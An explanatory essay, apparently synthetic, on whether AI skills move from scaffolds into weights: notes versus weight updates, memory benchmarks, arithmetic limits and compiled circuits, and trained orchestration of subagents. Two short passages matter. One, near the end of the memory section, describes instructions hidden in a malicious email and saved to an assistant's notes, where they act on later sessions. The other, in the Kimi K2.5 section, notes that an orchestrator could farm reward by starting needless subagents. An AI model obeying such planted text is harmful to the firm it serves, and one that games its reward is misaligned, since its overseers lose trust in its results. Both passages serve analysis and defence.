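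He also argues that an agent cannot keep adding to its cache of keys and values as it learns from more and more users. People compress what they learn, which helps them generalize. This is a good objection to keeping every conversation in context, but it has less force against a folder of notes, which is already compressed and which the model reads only in part. One firm's assistant also doesn't have to hold every other firm's experience. The developer may want to combine all that experience, and Patel calls it a waste that the 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing that serves users does nothing to improve the model. That is a reason for the developer to train on the experience, but a firm's assistant might still manage without such training.

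### Can a model learn a new field from a textbook?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger claim about the limits of context in the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He predicts that if a language model were trained on data without any linear algebra or anything that depends on it, and then given linear algebra textbooks in its context, it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

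Byrnes bases this on how transformers process text. To produce each token, the model passes its context through a fixed number of layers (a forward pass). Understanding the textbook takes many steps in sequence, because a reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks it takes more steps than the model has layers. The model can write notes as it goes, but its weights don't change, so at the next token it has to make sense of those notes from scratch, just as it does with the textbook. A human student can spend weeks on the same book, and her brain changes as she reads.

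One respondent replied that notes can shorten the sequence. Once the model has worked out what a matrix is and written a clear explanation, its early layers can process that explanation quickly, leaving the later layers free for the next idea. The cached keys and values would then work much like updated weights. Byrnes answered that textbooks are already full of clear explanations, and that the model's own notes only make the textbook longer. The respondent agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers.

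Byrnes says that nobody has run this experiment, so both sides are offering predictions. Earlier proofs that a language model with enough text can simulate any computer do not show which prediction is right, because a model could follow such a simulation without understanding its subject. The Llama model that learned to translate Manchu from material in its context is closer to a real test. But vocabulary and grammar rules depend on one another much less than the concepts of linear algebra do, so Byrnes could accept that result without changing his prediction.

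Byrnes proposes a smaller test in which a transformer is given the record of another program learning a video game. If the transformer has learned how to learn, it should keep improving after the record ends and beat the best play in it. Byrnes knows of no published experiment in which this happened. One commenter offered a counterexample but later agreed that he had misread the graph.

Even if Byrnes is right, it is unclear how much this limits an assistant at an importing firm. He thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task by combining familiar ideas, without learning anything new. Most office work can probably be done the same way. But he expects models to fail on private systems with many interlocking peculiarities unlike anything in their training, and some firms have such systems.

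### What the frozen-novice theorem assumes

Xu and colleagues turn the argument about skill into mathematics. Suppose contracts at the importing firm use 50 kinds of clause, and a house rule determines what happens when any two of them meet. There are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. The assistant has notes on *n* of the *N* pairs and gets those right. On the others it has to work out the answer from the examples in its notes, and it succeeds at most a fraction *a* of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

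*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × *a*

To reach a target accuracy *T*, it needs notes on at least

*n* ≥ *N* × (*T* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

pairs. With *a* = 0.6 and a target of 0.9, that is three-quarters of the pairs, or 919. Twice as many kinds of clause would mean about four times as many notes. A learner that fits the house rule itself needs a number of examples that depends on how complicated the rule is, and for a simple rule this could be a few dozen.

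The result depends almost entirely on *a*. If the model gets 90% of the unseen pairs right after reading its notes, the formula gives zero and no longer separates the two approaches. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that anyone can measure *a*. They expect it to be low for specialized material that was rare in training, such as a firm's own legal conventions. However, stronger models tend to infer rules better, and someone at the firm could write the rule down. Then *a* would measure how well the model applies a stated rule, which is usually easier than inferring one.

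The comparison also idealizes learning in the weights. The learner in the theorem is given the rule's general form and finds the version that fits the examples. Ordinary fine-tuning is not guaranteed to find that version. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with twenty facts, the small model used a fact much more reliably when the fact was in its prompt than when it had to rely on its weights.

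Other comparisons have had mixed results. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yao and colleagues in which agents did better when their reflections on past attempts were trained into the weights than when they were stored as text. The advantage was largest on new types of question. Xu and colleagues also cite work in which retrieval was better for adding facts, and a 2023 comparison in which fine-tuning and examples in the prompt generalized about equally well. Xu and colleagues did not test a frontier model, and they accept that their claim about performance would fail in any field where a fixed model with notes performs as well as an updated one on new combinations, given the same experience and computing budget.

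### MemoryArena: notes on tasks that depend on one another

Most memory benchmarks test recall of old conversations. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether agents can act on what they stored. Its 701 tasks average about seven sessions each, and later sessions depend on earlier ones. In the shopping tasks, an agent buys six products that have to fit together. In the travel tasks, it plans a trip for people who join a group one at a time, with requests such as a hotel rated higher than Rebecca's. The search tasks add one condition at a time, and the mathematics and physics tasks follow the chain of results in a real research paper. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), a study of one memory product, describes the tasks as testing different abilities, from remembering an exact item to reusing a procedure.

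He et al. gave some agents their whole history as text and others a memory system. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of two models completed in full.

| Tasks | GPT-5-mini, whole history | GPT-5-mini, Mem0 notes | GPT-5-mini, retrieval by embeddings | Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6, retrieval by embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (150) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
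| Group travel (270) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Web search (221) | 6 | 24 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| Mathematics (40) | 21 | 18 | 25 | 37 | 37 |
| Physics (20) | 50 | 25 | 50 | 40 | 63 |

They contrast these scores with those on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, where they say current memory systems score close to the maximum. That can be true only with strong models, since Mem0 did much worse on LoCoMo when Yan and colleagues tested it with the small model. The gap is still real, because an agent may be able to say what it bought last week and still buy something incompatible today.

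The zeros for group travel exaggerate the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 89% of the travellers' constraints when it had its whole history, compared with 52% for GPT-5-mini. If a trip had 40 constraints and the model met each one independently 89% of the time, it would get the whole trip right only about 1% of the time. The model's ability clearly matters. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the test with the small model Qwen3-8B, and no kind of memory raised the share of constraints satisfied above 4%.

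But the memory systems still performed poorly with a better model. Sonnet 4.6 met 42% of the travel constraints with retrieval by embeddings, and 12% and 15% with two systems that store processed notes. With only the notes, it lost most of what it could do with the complete record. This is a problem for the sixth-month assistant, whose complete record no longer fits in any context window. He and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop: the notes were compressed or out of order, and nobody had trained the models to work with these memory systems. Training like Yu and colleagues' might fix the second problem.

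Besides losing information, agents also failed to use information they had. He and colleagues gave agents near-perfect notes, with the correct results of all earlier sessions and a short description of how to proceed. Success rose by 16 percentage points in mathematics, from 26%, but by only 5 points in travel and search and less than 2 in shopping. In one of the travel examples, the model overlooked a lunch price in a history of about 20,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 tokens, so the size of the context window was not the obstacle.

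MemoryArena is evidence against the claim that any capable model can use its notes well, at least for the models it tested, which are no longer the strongest. It doesn't support the claim that updating the weights would work better, because none of the agents it compared had their weights updated.

### When accumulated notes raise later success

The search results also show the clearest gain from notes in MemoryArena. GPT-5-mini scored 6% with its whole history and 28% with a simple keyword search over its past work. These histories average over 120,000 tokens, and selecting the right passages helped more than having the whole history.

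*Learning on the Job* (2026) tests an agent that learns from feedback while its weights stay fixed. The agent was told whether its work had succeeded, received corrections afterwards, and stored what it learned in an external memory. With Mistral Large, its success rate on a single attempt was 2.6 times that of the same model with a fixed set of documents to search. It also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The improvement appeared again with Claude Sonnet 5.

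This is good evidence that experience can improve an agent whose weights never change. However, a ratio is a poor measure of how reliable the agent became, since going from 10% to 26% is also 2.6 times. If the memory contained corrections for the same tasks that the agent later solved, some of the gain came from recalling answers, which is useful but falls short of learning a new skill. The agent also received verdicts and corrections, which Patel expects to be scarce in many jobs.

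### Using both

Several researchers think that learning outside the weights and learning in them should work together. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose a system with a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory that lasts between tasks. While working, the system saves and retrieves experiences so it can adapt immediately. In quiet periods, it reviews the stored material and occasionally trains the core model on it. This training is meant to extract general lessons, while individual facts stay in the long-term memory.

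They argue against relying on notes alone because the store either grows without limit or has to discard things that may turn out to matter. They argue against frequent weight updates because of the forgetting described earlier. The proposal is a framework with no experiments, so it shows how the parts could fit together but not that the combination performs better. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* tests the related idea that training may be able to make more targeted changes if the model can tell from its context which task it is facing.

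Xu and colleagues propose a similar design. They would keep personal, temporary and fast-changing information in notes, and train only selected lessons into small add-ons that can be switched off. Before an update takes effect, the developer would check where its examples came from and whether it had weakened older abilities. Cursor's Composer already roughly follows this division between notes and training.

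### The assistant in its sixth month

Notes can store facts about the firm, such as delivery days, contact names and which customer wants every quote in German. They can also store procedures and corrections. If a manager explained in June that quotes above a certain value need a second signature, the assistant can follow that rule in October as long as it opens the right file. *Learning on the Job* provides direct evidence of this kind of improvement. Unlike a person who remembers the rule, the assistant has to reread it in each session, but this mostly just makes it more expensive to run.

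Keeping many connected commitments consistent is harder. A late shipment may affect a warehouse booking, two customers' orders and a discount that depends on the delivery date. Even if the notes contain all these facts, the MemoryArena results give little reason to trust the assistant to apply them together. A stronger model, or one trained with its memory system, might be able to.

Notes also have not been shown to carry the judgment about prices that experienced staff develop. Suppose the assistant sends three quotes a week, or 78 in six months, and divides them equally between two pricing approaches. If customers accept 40% of one group and 50% of the other, the 10-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 11 points. The firm's own quotes do not yet show which approach works better, so training on them would not help either. A developer could find the pattern by training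 on quotes from thousands of firms, if the firms allowed it. This is the best reason for weight updates in this case, though the developer could also put the result in a note and give it to every assistant.

The arguments of Byrnes and of Xu and colleagues apply most directly if the firm has its own elaborate way of working, such as a method for rating risk with dozens of interdependent terms. A person might find the method baffling at first and natural after five months. Nobody has shown that either notes or today's weight updates can give an assistant the same fluency. The firm could measure the effect of notes by asking the assistant to rate unfamiliar combinations of risks, first with only the manual and then with six months of notes.

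The notes also need checking as they accumulate. If the assistant saves text from a malicious email, instructions hidden in it can affect every later session that reads the note. Suppose the assistant handles 100 messages a day and saves such text from one message in 10,000. If nobody checks or deletes anything, the chance of at least one such note after 125 days is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁵⁰⁰, or about 71%, by Xu and colleagues' formula for independent events. Someone at the firm can at least open the folder and delete the line.

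## Why do models still run code to compute exactly?

The assistant at the importing firm also has to calculate accurately. Suppose a customer wants a quote for 4,750 lamps. The assistant has to multiply the quantity by the unit price, convert the total into euros, add the duty and save the quote in the customer's folder. Most agents would write and run a short program to do this.

The program calculates the price and saves the quote. The calculation could move into the weights because it uses numbers already in the context, but saving the quote could not, because it is an action.

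Many programs also calculate with data that the model has not read. If the firm wants the total of 200,000 past sales, a program can open the file, add up one column and print a single number. Even a model that did arithmetic perfectly would have to read every row into its context to compute the total itself. At ten tokens a row, that is 2 million tokens, twice the capacity of a 1-million-token context window.

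### What a single pass can compute

A model with 40 layers produces each token in 40 stages. Each stage can do thousands of things in parallel, but only later stages can use the results. A calculation that takes 200 steps in strict order doesn't fit in those 40 stages unless a shortcut does many of the steps at once.

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that a transformer's single pass, with realistic limits on numerical precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length. Some of them are threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

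Ordinary arithmetic has the necessary shortcuts. To add 3,997 and 2,005 on paper, we work from right to left, and the 1 carried out of the units passes through two columns before it reaches the thousands. A circuit can check for carries into every column at once. A column receives a 1 if the digits in some column further right add up to 10 or more and the digits in each column in between add up to at least 9. Longer numbers need more of these checks but no more layers. Sah points out that multiplication and division are also in TC0.

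A circuit within the depth limit can multiply five-digit numbers, so the limit doesn't explain why a model gets such a multiplication wrong. Training may not have found the circuit. The limit matters more for long calculations without a known shortcut, such as running an arbitrary program in which each step depends on the last. Computer scientists believe that circuits of fixed depth cannot do this in general, although nobody has proved it.

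Written reasoning gets around the limit because the model runs through its layers again for each new token, and each pass can use what the model has already written. Earlier proofs showed that a model reasoning this way can simulate a Turing machine. But a Turing machine is slow because it moves along its tape one cell at a time, so simulating an ordinary program of *t* steps this way can take on the order of *t*² tokens.

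*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes a much shorter method. The model writes each change to memory as an address and a value. To read address 12, attention finds the most recent entry for that address and copies its value, without passing through the cells in between. For an input of length *n*, the whole program takes on the order of *t* × log²(*n* + *t*) tokens, or *t* × log(*n* + *t*) if it uses no multiplication, division or remainders.

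For a program that runs for a million steps on a short input, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, going through a Turing machine takes a trillion tokens, while the new method takes 400 million, or 20 million without multiplication. Li and colleagues also prove that written reasoning cannot do much better, because the model has to write out each value and longer values take more tokens.

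As with Zubić and colleagues' theorem, training might never find the weights that these proofs describe. In the simplest version of the construction, the model must also get wider as the calculation gets longer, so no single model covers every length. Two other versions keep the width fixed. One lets the model reason in vectors instead of words, and the other adds a recurrent layer.

### How small errors multiply

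Each extra step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes *t* steps correctly with probability *p*ᵗ. A model that is 99.9% accurate per step completes 1,000 steps correctly about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for one that is 99.99% accurate.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can complete with a success rate *s*:

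*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of one half, *H* is about 693 steps at 99.9% per-step accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%. Making a tenth as many errors allows a calculation ten times as long, so a tiny gain in single-step accuracy can matter a great deal.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, and that the model never corrects itself. To test models on real sequences, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of five-letter words with a number for each. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first word, but without written reasoning, fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by the 15th turn.

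Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later ones, and using a larger model did not solve this. A calculation that assumes a constant error rate can therefore be too optimistic.

Written reasoning helped with both problems. Planted mistakes did not affect the reasoning models, which could also complete many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of the limits of the strongest models now.

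### What models can work out unaided

In more recent tests, accuracy still falls as numbers get longer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without written reasoning, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but five-digit ones are too hard for frontier models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits and every model failed at 15.

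The drop in accuracy from eight digits to 15 is roughly what would happen if errors compounded with each step. Long multiplication takes 64 single-digit products for two eight-digit numbers and 225 for two 15-digit numbers. If a model multiplies eight-digit numbers correctly half the time, and each single-digit product is equally likely to go wrong, it would multiply 15-digit numbers correctly only about 9% of the time. Addition is easier because the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

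Most of the models tested in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) made a noticeable number of errors when adding two 20-digit numbers. The test included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most errors came from misaligned columns or wrong carries, including 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini's. The exception to this pattern of frequent errors was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually added the numbers with a short Python script. That model already decided for itself whether to use code, but the exact addition still happened outside it, when a processor ran the script.

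Stronger models have come out since these tests, and some probably do better. The tests also used different models and conditions, so their results don't form a single curve.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026), of the software company LeanMCP, asked the open model gpt-oss-120b to compute an MD5 hash, a calculation it could not shorten or guess. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. It mixes four 32-bit numbers with the text over 64 rounds, each of which needs the exact result of the one before. The model had a tool for each basic operation. The tools did the arithmetic, so the model mainly had to copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next, over 196 calls.

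On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint got it right. If errors were independent, that 62% success rate would imply about 99.75% accuracy per call. But another 71 runs on those servers produced no fingerprint. Many stopped early or got stuck in loops, although some were development runs that the researchers cut short. On a second provider's servers, only two runs finished, and both were wrong.

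The errors were also far from independent. Seven of the longer runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, which never happened in a successful run. The success rate collapsed when the software removed the model's private reasoning between calls. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 had similarly dropped under the harness that discarded its reasoning. Whether a long calculation succeeds therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the weights.

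In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the tools with further runs of the same model, so the model did the arithmetic itself. It ran each operation three times, and software returned the majority answer. If each run is wrong 1% of the time and the runs are independent, two or more of the three are wrong about 0.03% of the time. They report that this setup can also compute a whole fingerprint, and that the model's copying errors caused most of the remaining failures.

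Voting across several runs works less well when the runs tend to make the same mistake. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication by small models, found that when the tens digit of a simple product was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 94% of the time, compared with about 45% by chance. One model family, Gemma, did not show this pattern. Where the pattern occurs, the model has calculated something about the answer correctly and its errors are not random, so repeated attempts may not be independent checks.

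### Building a computer out of weights

Engineers can also set a model's weights directly instead of training it. In 2023, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* described how a transformer with suitable weights could act as a simple computer if software ran it in a loop. The input contained both the program and its data.

Christos Tzamos and colleagues at the company Percepta built a faster version. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a seven-layer transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple set of instructions that other software can translate C programs into. Percepta advertises in its *Field Notes* (2026) that the transformer can run arbitrary C programs for millions of steps.

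The transformer adds 3 and 5 without using an outside program. It reads four instructions: store 3, store 5, add, and output the result. It then records what each instruction does, with 3 in the first entry, 5 in the second and 8 in the third. Finally, it outputs 8 and halts.

The transformer can't overwrite anything it has written, so it has to find the current contents of memory by looking back through this record. Attention gives each earlier entry a score and picks the highest. Percepta labels address *j* with the pair (2*j*, −*j*²) and searches for address *i* with the pair (*i*, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the score

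2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²

which is highest when *j* = *i*. In a search for address 3, for example, addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Because each label is a pair of numbers, the software can treat it as a point on a plane and use geometry to find the highest score without checking every point. The time for one lookup then grows with the logarithm of the record's length instead of the length itself.

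Tzamos reports that the system runs at over 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and uses at most five tokens per instruction. It solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running a Sudoku program, and Tzamos says the result must be correct if the program is. In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, the blogger @austegard.com set out to check these claims and accepted the main one, that LLMs can be computers.

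This is good evidence that a transformer can run programs exactly, but this transformer is not a language model. Its layers contain only about 64,000 weights, and it runs programs that somebody else has to write. Percepta suggests combining such a component with a general model, which would choose the program. The post also exaggerates the need for such a component by saying that it is nearly impossible for language models to multiply two numbers without tools. Most models can multiply three-digit numbers even without written reasoning.

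*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) builds a computer with 22 types of instruction into eight transformer layers. Each pass through the layers executes one instruction, and software repeats the pass until the program ends. Loom stores its program and data in a table of fixed size, whereas Percepta's record gets longer with every step. The default version can hold a program of up to 928 instructions and works with 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so calculations with larger numbers have to use several 8-bit numbers to represent each one.

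All 22 of Loom's instructions share one layer that subtracts. Turkcan proved the layer correct and checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. Loom represents each bit as +1 or −1, and its final layer restores slightly drifted values, such as 0.95, to exactly +1 or −1. Small inaccuracies therefore don't build up from one instruction to the next the way they do in a model's written reasoning. Ordinary digital hardware stays reliable over billions of steps for the same reason.

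### Arithmetic circuits inside a language model

Percepta and Loom leave open whether a model that already handles language could contain such a circuit. In a preprint dated November 2026, Sah reports adding arithmetic circuits to two language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Sah is an independent researcher and the sole author, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. A compiler calculated the new weights from a description of the circuit, without any training examples.

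Each layer of these models works on a list of 2,560 numbers for every token. Sah makes the list longer and reserves the new places for the circuit, so the circuit doesn't overwrite anything the model uses for language. The part added to Granite has about 1.3 million nonzero weights, less than 0.04% of the model.

One obstacle was that these models rescale their lists of numbers before each layer. The scaling factor changes from token to token, sometimes by more than 250 times, which is harmless in language modeling but would ruin exact arithmetic. The circuit therefore stores a reference value next to each number. If it stores 7 with a reference of 1, and the model multiplies both by 0.2, they become 1.4 and 0.2. A later part of the circuit recovers the 7 from their ratio.

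The tests used addition, subtraction and multiplication of whole numbers with up to six digits. In the headline comparison, Granite scored 99.17% and Qwen scored 100% with the circuit, against 42.2% and 61.7% after fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. But these figures come from different measurements, and the table also includes a closer comparison.

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| **Main test** | | |
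| Digits produced by the circuit are correct | 99.17% | 100% |
| Stricter score for the printed answer | 90.75% | 99.50% |
| **Separate comparison** | | |
| Original model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 12,800 examples | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| With the circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |

The circuit still has a large lead in the separate comparison. However, fine-tuning made Qwen worse, so better fine-tuning would probably have narrowed the gap. Sah also tested a version of Granite that passed problems to a Python program, and that version got every answer right.

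"Six-digit arithmetic" also includes less multiplication than the phrase suggests. The lengths of the two numbers can add up to at most seven digits, so the circuit can multiply 123 by 4,567 but not two four-digit numbers. It leaves longer problems to the original model. It does not support division, which Sah says was a practical choice, and it cannot run a loop of arbitrary length. The compiler can make circuits for up to eight digits, but someone has to choose the size in advance. Such a circuit is finite, and Zubić and colleagues' proof already implied that a large enough recurrent model could in principle absorb a finite tool.

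Granite's few errors in the main test came from the limited precision of the numbers the chip used. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent every whole number only up to 256 (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026, *LM²*). Above that it skips some values, so a circuit that adds several products can lose a carry. When Sah ran only the circuit in a more precise 32-bit format, its digits were correct on every problem.

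The circuits seem to have done little harm to the models' other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, Granite scored 74.2% with the circuit and 73.2% without it. The circuit also stayed inactive in all 11,134 tests on text that should not trigger it.

Even a correct result can disrupt the model's reasoning if it is in an unfamiliar format. Granite normally reads and writes numbers in chunks of up to three digits. When an earlier version of the circuit wrote one digit at a time, Granite's score on a set of 60 word problems fell from 68% to 37%. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, but the unfamiliar format led to errors when Granite continued from the result. A Python tool could cause the same problem if it returned a result in an unfamiliar format.

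If the results hold up, they show that exact calculation of a fixed size can run inside a language model's weights. They are not evidence of absorption, because an engineer built the circuit, a small processor, into the weights instead of training the model to develop it.

### What one multiplication costs

A processor can multiply 123 by 4,567 with a single instruction. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, and Sah lists 6.86 billion operations per token for the original Granite. The answer, 561,741, is two tokens long in Granite, so writing it takes about 14 billion operations.

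This comparison strongly favours the processor over computing in the weights, but it leaves out the operations the model uses to call the processor. If Granite writes 30 tokens to request a Python calculation, those tokens alone take over 200 billion operations, and the model still has to write the answer afterwards. For one small multiplication, a circuit in the weights could therefore take fewer operations.

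The circuit also slows the model, because it runs for every token whether or not there is anything to calculate. With Sah's more efficient software, the circuit barely changed the number of operations per token. But Granite took 130 milliseconds to read a prompt of 2,048 tokens, up from 96, because chips handle many small extra calculations inefficiently. A model that rarely does arithmetic would waste most of that extra time.

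For long calculations, the balance shifts toward running code. A program of 100 tokens can contain a loop that runs for a billion instructions, and the model only has to write the program and read the result. A processor that executes a billion instructions per second would finish in one second. At 30,000 tokens per second and five tokens per instruction, Percepta's transformer would need about 46 hours. Although Percepta's network is tiny, running it in the ordinary way in software would take about 130,000 operations per token, or over 600,000 per five-token instruction. Running the same interpreter through a model with billions of weights would take far more computation.

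Chawla and Dhiman give an example from a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Other developers had compiled a processor into it and used that processor to run a very small language model that writes stories. Qwen3.5-4B had to generate about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story. Chawla and Dhiman instead designed a story generator whose calculations they could compile directly into added layers. This generator needs one token per character.

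That saving came with lower quality and less flexibility. The new generator predicted text less well than the earlier one, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 (lower is better). It also only writes stories, whereas a processor can run any program that fits in its memory. The combined model takes up 18.1 GB, although its host, Qwen3.5-0.8B, would take up only about 1.6 GB at 16 bits per weight.

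Computation in the weights would therefore be most useful for short, fixed calculations that come up often. An assistant drafting a letter with a dozen prices could work out each one as it writes, instead of stopping for a dozen tool calls. In Sah's tests, after the circuit supplied a number, Granite continued the sentence normally in 98% of cases and Qwen did so in all cases. An offline device could also benefit, but only if it has no convenient way to run a program. Any device that can run the model has a processor, so the obstacle would usually be the software or its permissions.

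Permissions may be the better reason to move exact computation into the weights. A shell that can multiply two numbers can often also delete files, unless the scaffold restricts it. A firm that wanted only calculations could remove the shell and rely on a circuit in the weights, which has no access to the disk. It could get much the same protection from a calculator tool that accepts only arithmetic, which would be far easier to build and test.

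## How much of the coordination of several agents has moved into the model?

Suppose the importing firm's lamp supplier closes, and the assistant must find out which of 20 other factories could replace it by March. For each factory it needs the price, the safety certificates and the delivery time, which may mean reading hundreds of web pages. One run of the model could check the factories one by one, but many scaffolds would divide the job among several runs.

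Dividing the job saves time because the runs can search in parallel. Each run has its own context window, so pages about one factory do not take up the space needed for another. A run that did not write the recommendation can also check it without having the first run's reasoning in its context.

### One question, two ways to organize the work

In a fixed workflow, a developer decides in advance how to divide the work. For the lamp question, the code might start 20 runs, one for each factory, with prompts that differ only in the factory's name. When all 20 finish, the code pastes their reports into the prompt of another run, which writes a recommendation. A final run checks it. The model does the research, but the code determines how many runs there are, what each one reads and where the results go.

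This works well if every factory needs the same research. But if a new safety rule requires a certificate that only five of the factories hold, the code still researches all 20 in full, because nobody wrote a step for dropping factories.

The alternative is to let a model act as the orchestrator. The scaffold gives the model a tool for starting subagents, and the model decides when to use it. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, defines the job as setting each subagent's role, model, tools and prompt. For the lamp question, the orchestrator might first search the certificate register itself and rule out 15 factories. It could then start five subagents and tell them to find prices and delivery times but skip the certificates. If one report contained two different delivery dates, it could start another subagent to find out which was right.

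The model now outputs the decisions that the developer once wrote into the fixed workflow. The scaffold still starts the runs, passes on the prompts and returns the reports. A model can coordinate agents badly, for example by starting 20 subagents for a question that one search would answer.

### Training a model to delegate

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its open model K2.5 to make these decisions and described the method in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Among the industrial systems covered by *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), K2.5 is the only one whose developer reports training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Other companies may do the same without publishing it.

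During this training, only the orchestrator learns. The subagents run on earlier, frozen versions of the model. If both learned, one could not tell from a wrong final answer whether the orchestrator had divided the task badly or a subagent had made a mistake. With the subagents frozen, their reports can be treated like search results, as inputs the orchestrator has to work with.

The reward has three parts:

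*r* = λ₁ × *r*(parallel) + λ₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance term scores the final result. With that term alone, an orchestrator can learn to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse, so the parallel term rewards it for starting subagents. But the orchestrator could then earn reward by starting many unnecessary subagents. The finish term counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the parallel and finish terms, to zero, so only the performance term remains at the end of training.

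Moonshot also limits the length of each attempt, measured in critical steps. For each stage of the work, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + most steps taken by any one subagent)

In the lamp example, suppose the orchestrator takes one step to search the register and one to start five subagents, which take 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 steps. The total is 52 steps, but only 1 + (1 + 12) = 14 are critical. If one subagent did 46 of the 50 steps and the others did one each, the total would still be 52, but 48 would be critical. The limit therefore favours an even division of the work. It does not depend on the total amount of work, so the model learns to save time but not computation.

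The training prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel, although Moonshot chose tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limits. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. The finished system, called Agent Swarm, did better than a single K2.5 agent on all three of Moonshot's tests:

| Test | One agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure information) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
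| WideSearch (collecting many facts, F1 score) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Moonshot designed its own test to include very large jobs that suit parallel work, so the gain there is the least surprising. On BrowseComp, a single agent achieved most of the improvement without subagents, reaching 74.9% when the scaffold discarded its old history as the context filled up. The swarm scored 3.5 points higher, but the report does not show that the two systems used the same number of tokens.

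The gain in speed is larger. According to the report, a single agent takes 3 to 4.5 times as long as the swarm on WideSearch, with the biggest savings at the highest target scores. The announcement on Kimi's website gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps, so it may not be a measurement of actual time. It also claims an 80% shorter running time in internal evaluations.

K2.5 is good evidence that training can move the decision to delegate into the weights. It is weaker evidence of how much this training helped, because Moonshot's main results compare the swarm with a single agent, not with the same model using subagents before the training. The subagents still run outside the orchestrator, and the scaffold has to start each one. Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents for K2.5 and up to 300 for its successor, K2.6.

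*SwarmResearch* (2026) comes closer to separating the orchestrator's decisions from the rest of the work. In one setup, coding subagents kept improving earlier solutions to a problem. The orchestrator could only choose which solution the next subagent should start from, and could not write prompts or suggest ideas. The subagents used Minimax-M2.5, but that model struggled to make even this one choice, so the experimenters used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator. In a fuller version with a budget of $50 per task, the system matched or beat its rivals on 13 of 15 open-ended optimization tasks.

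Strong subagents can matter more than a strong orchestrator, though. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested orchestrated teams that mixed strong and weak models on a web research test. In all three model families, teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak subagents and a strong orchestrator. This may be because that kind of task depends more on reading web pages well than on dividing up the search.

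### Filtering with code instead of delegating

A model can also keep its context small by writing a program, as it could for the firm's 200,000 past sales. To compare lamp prices, it could write a script that opens 20 catalogues and prints only the relevant line from each. Anthropic describes this as moving an orchestration decision from the scaffold to the model, because the model now chooses which results it reads and which go straight into the next step.

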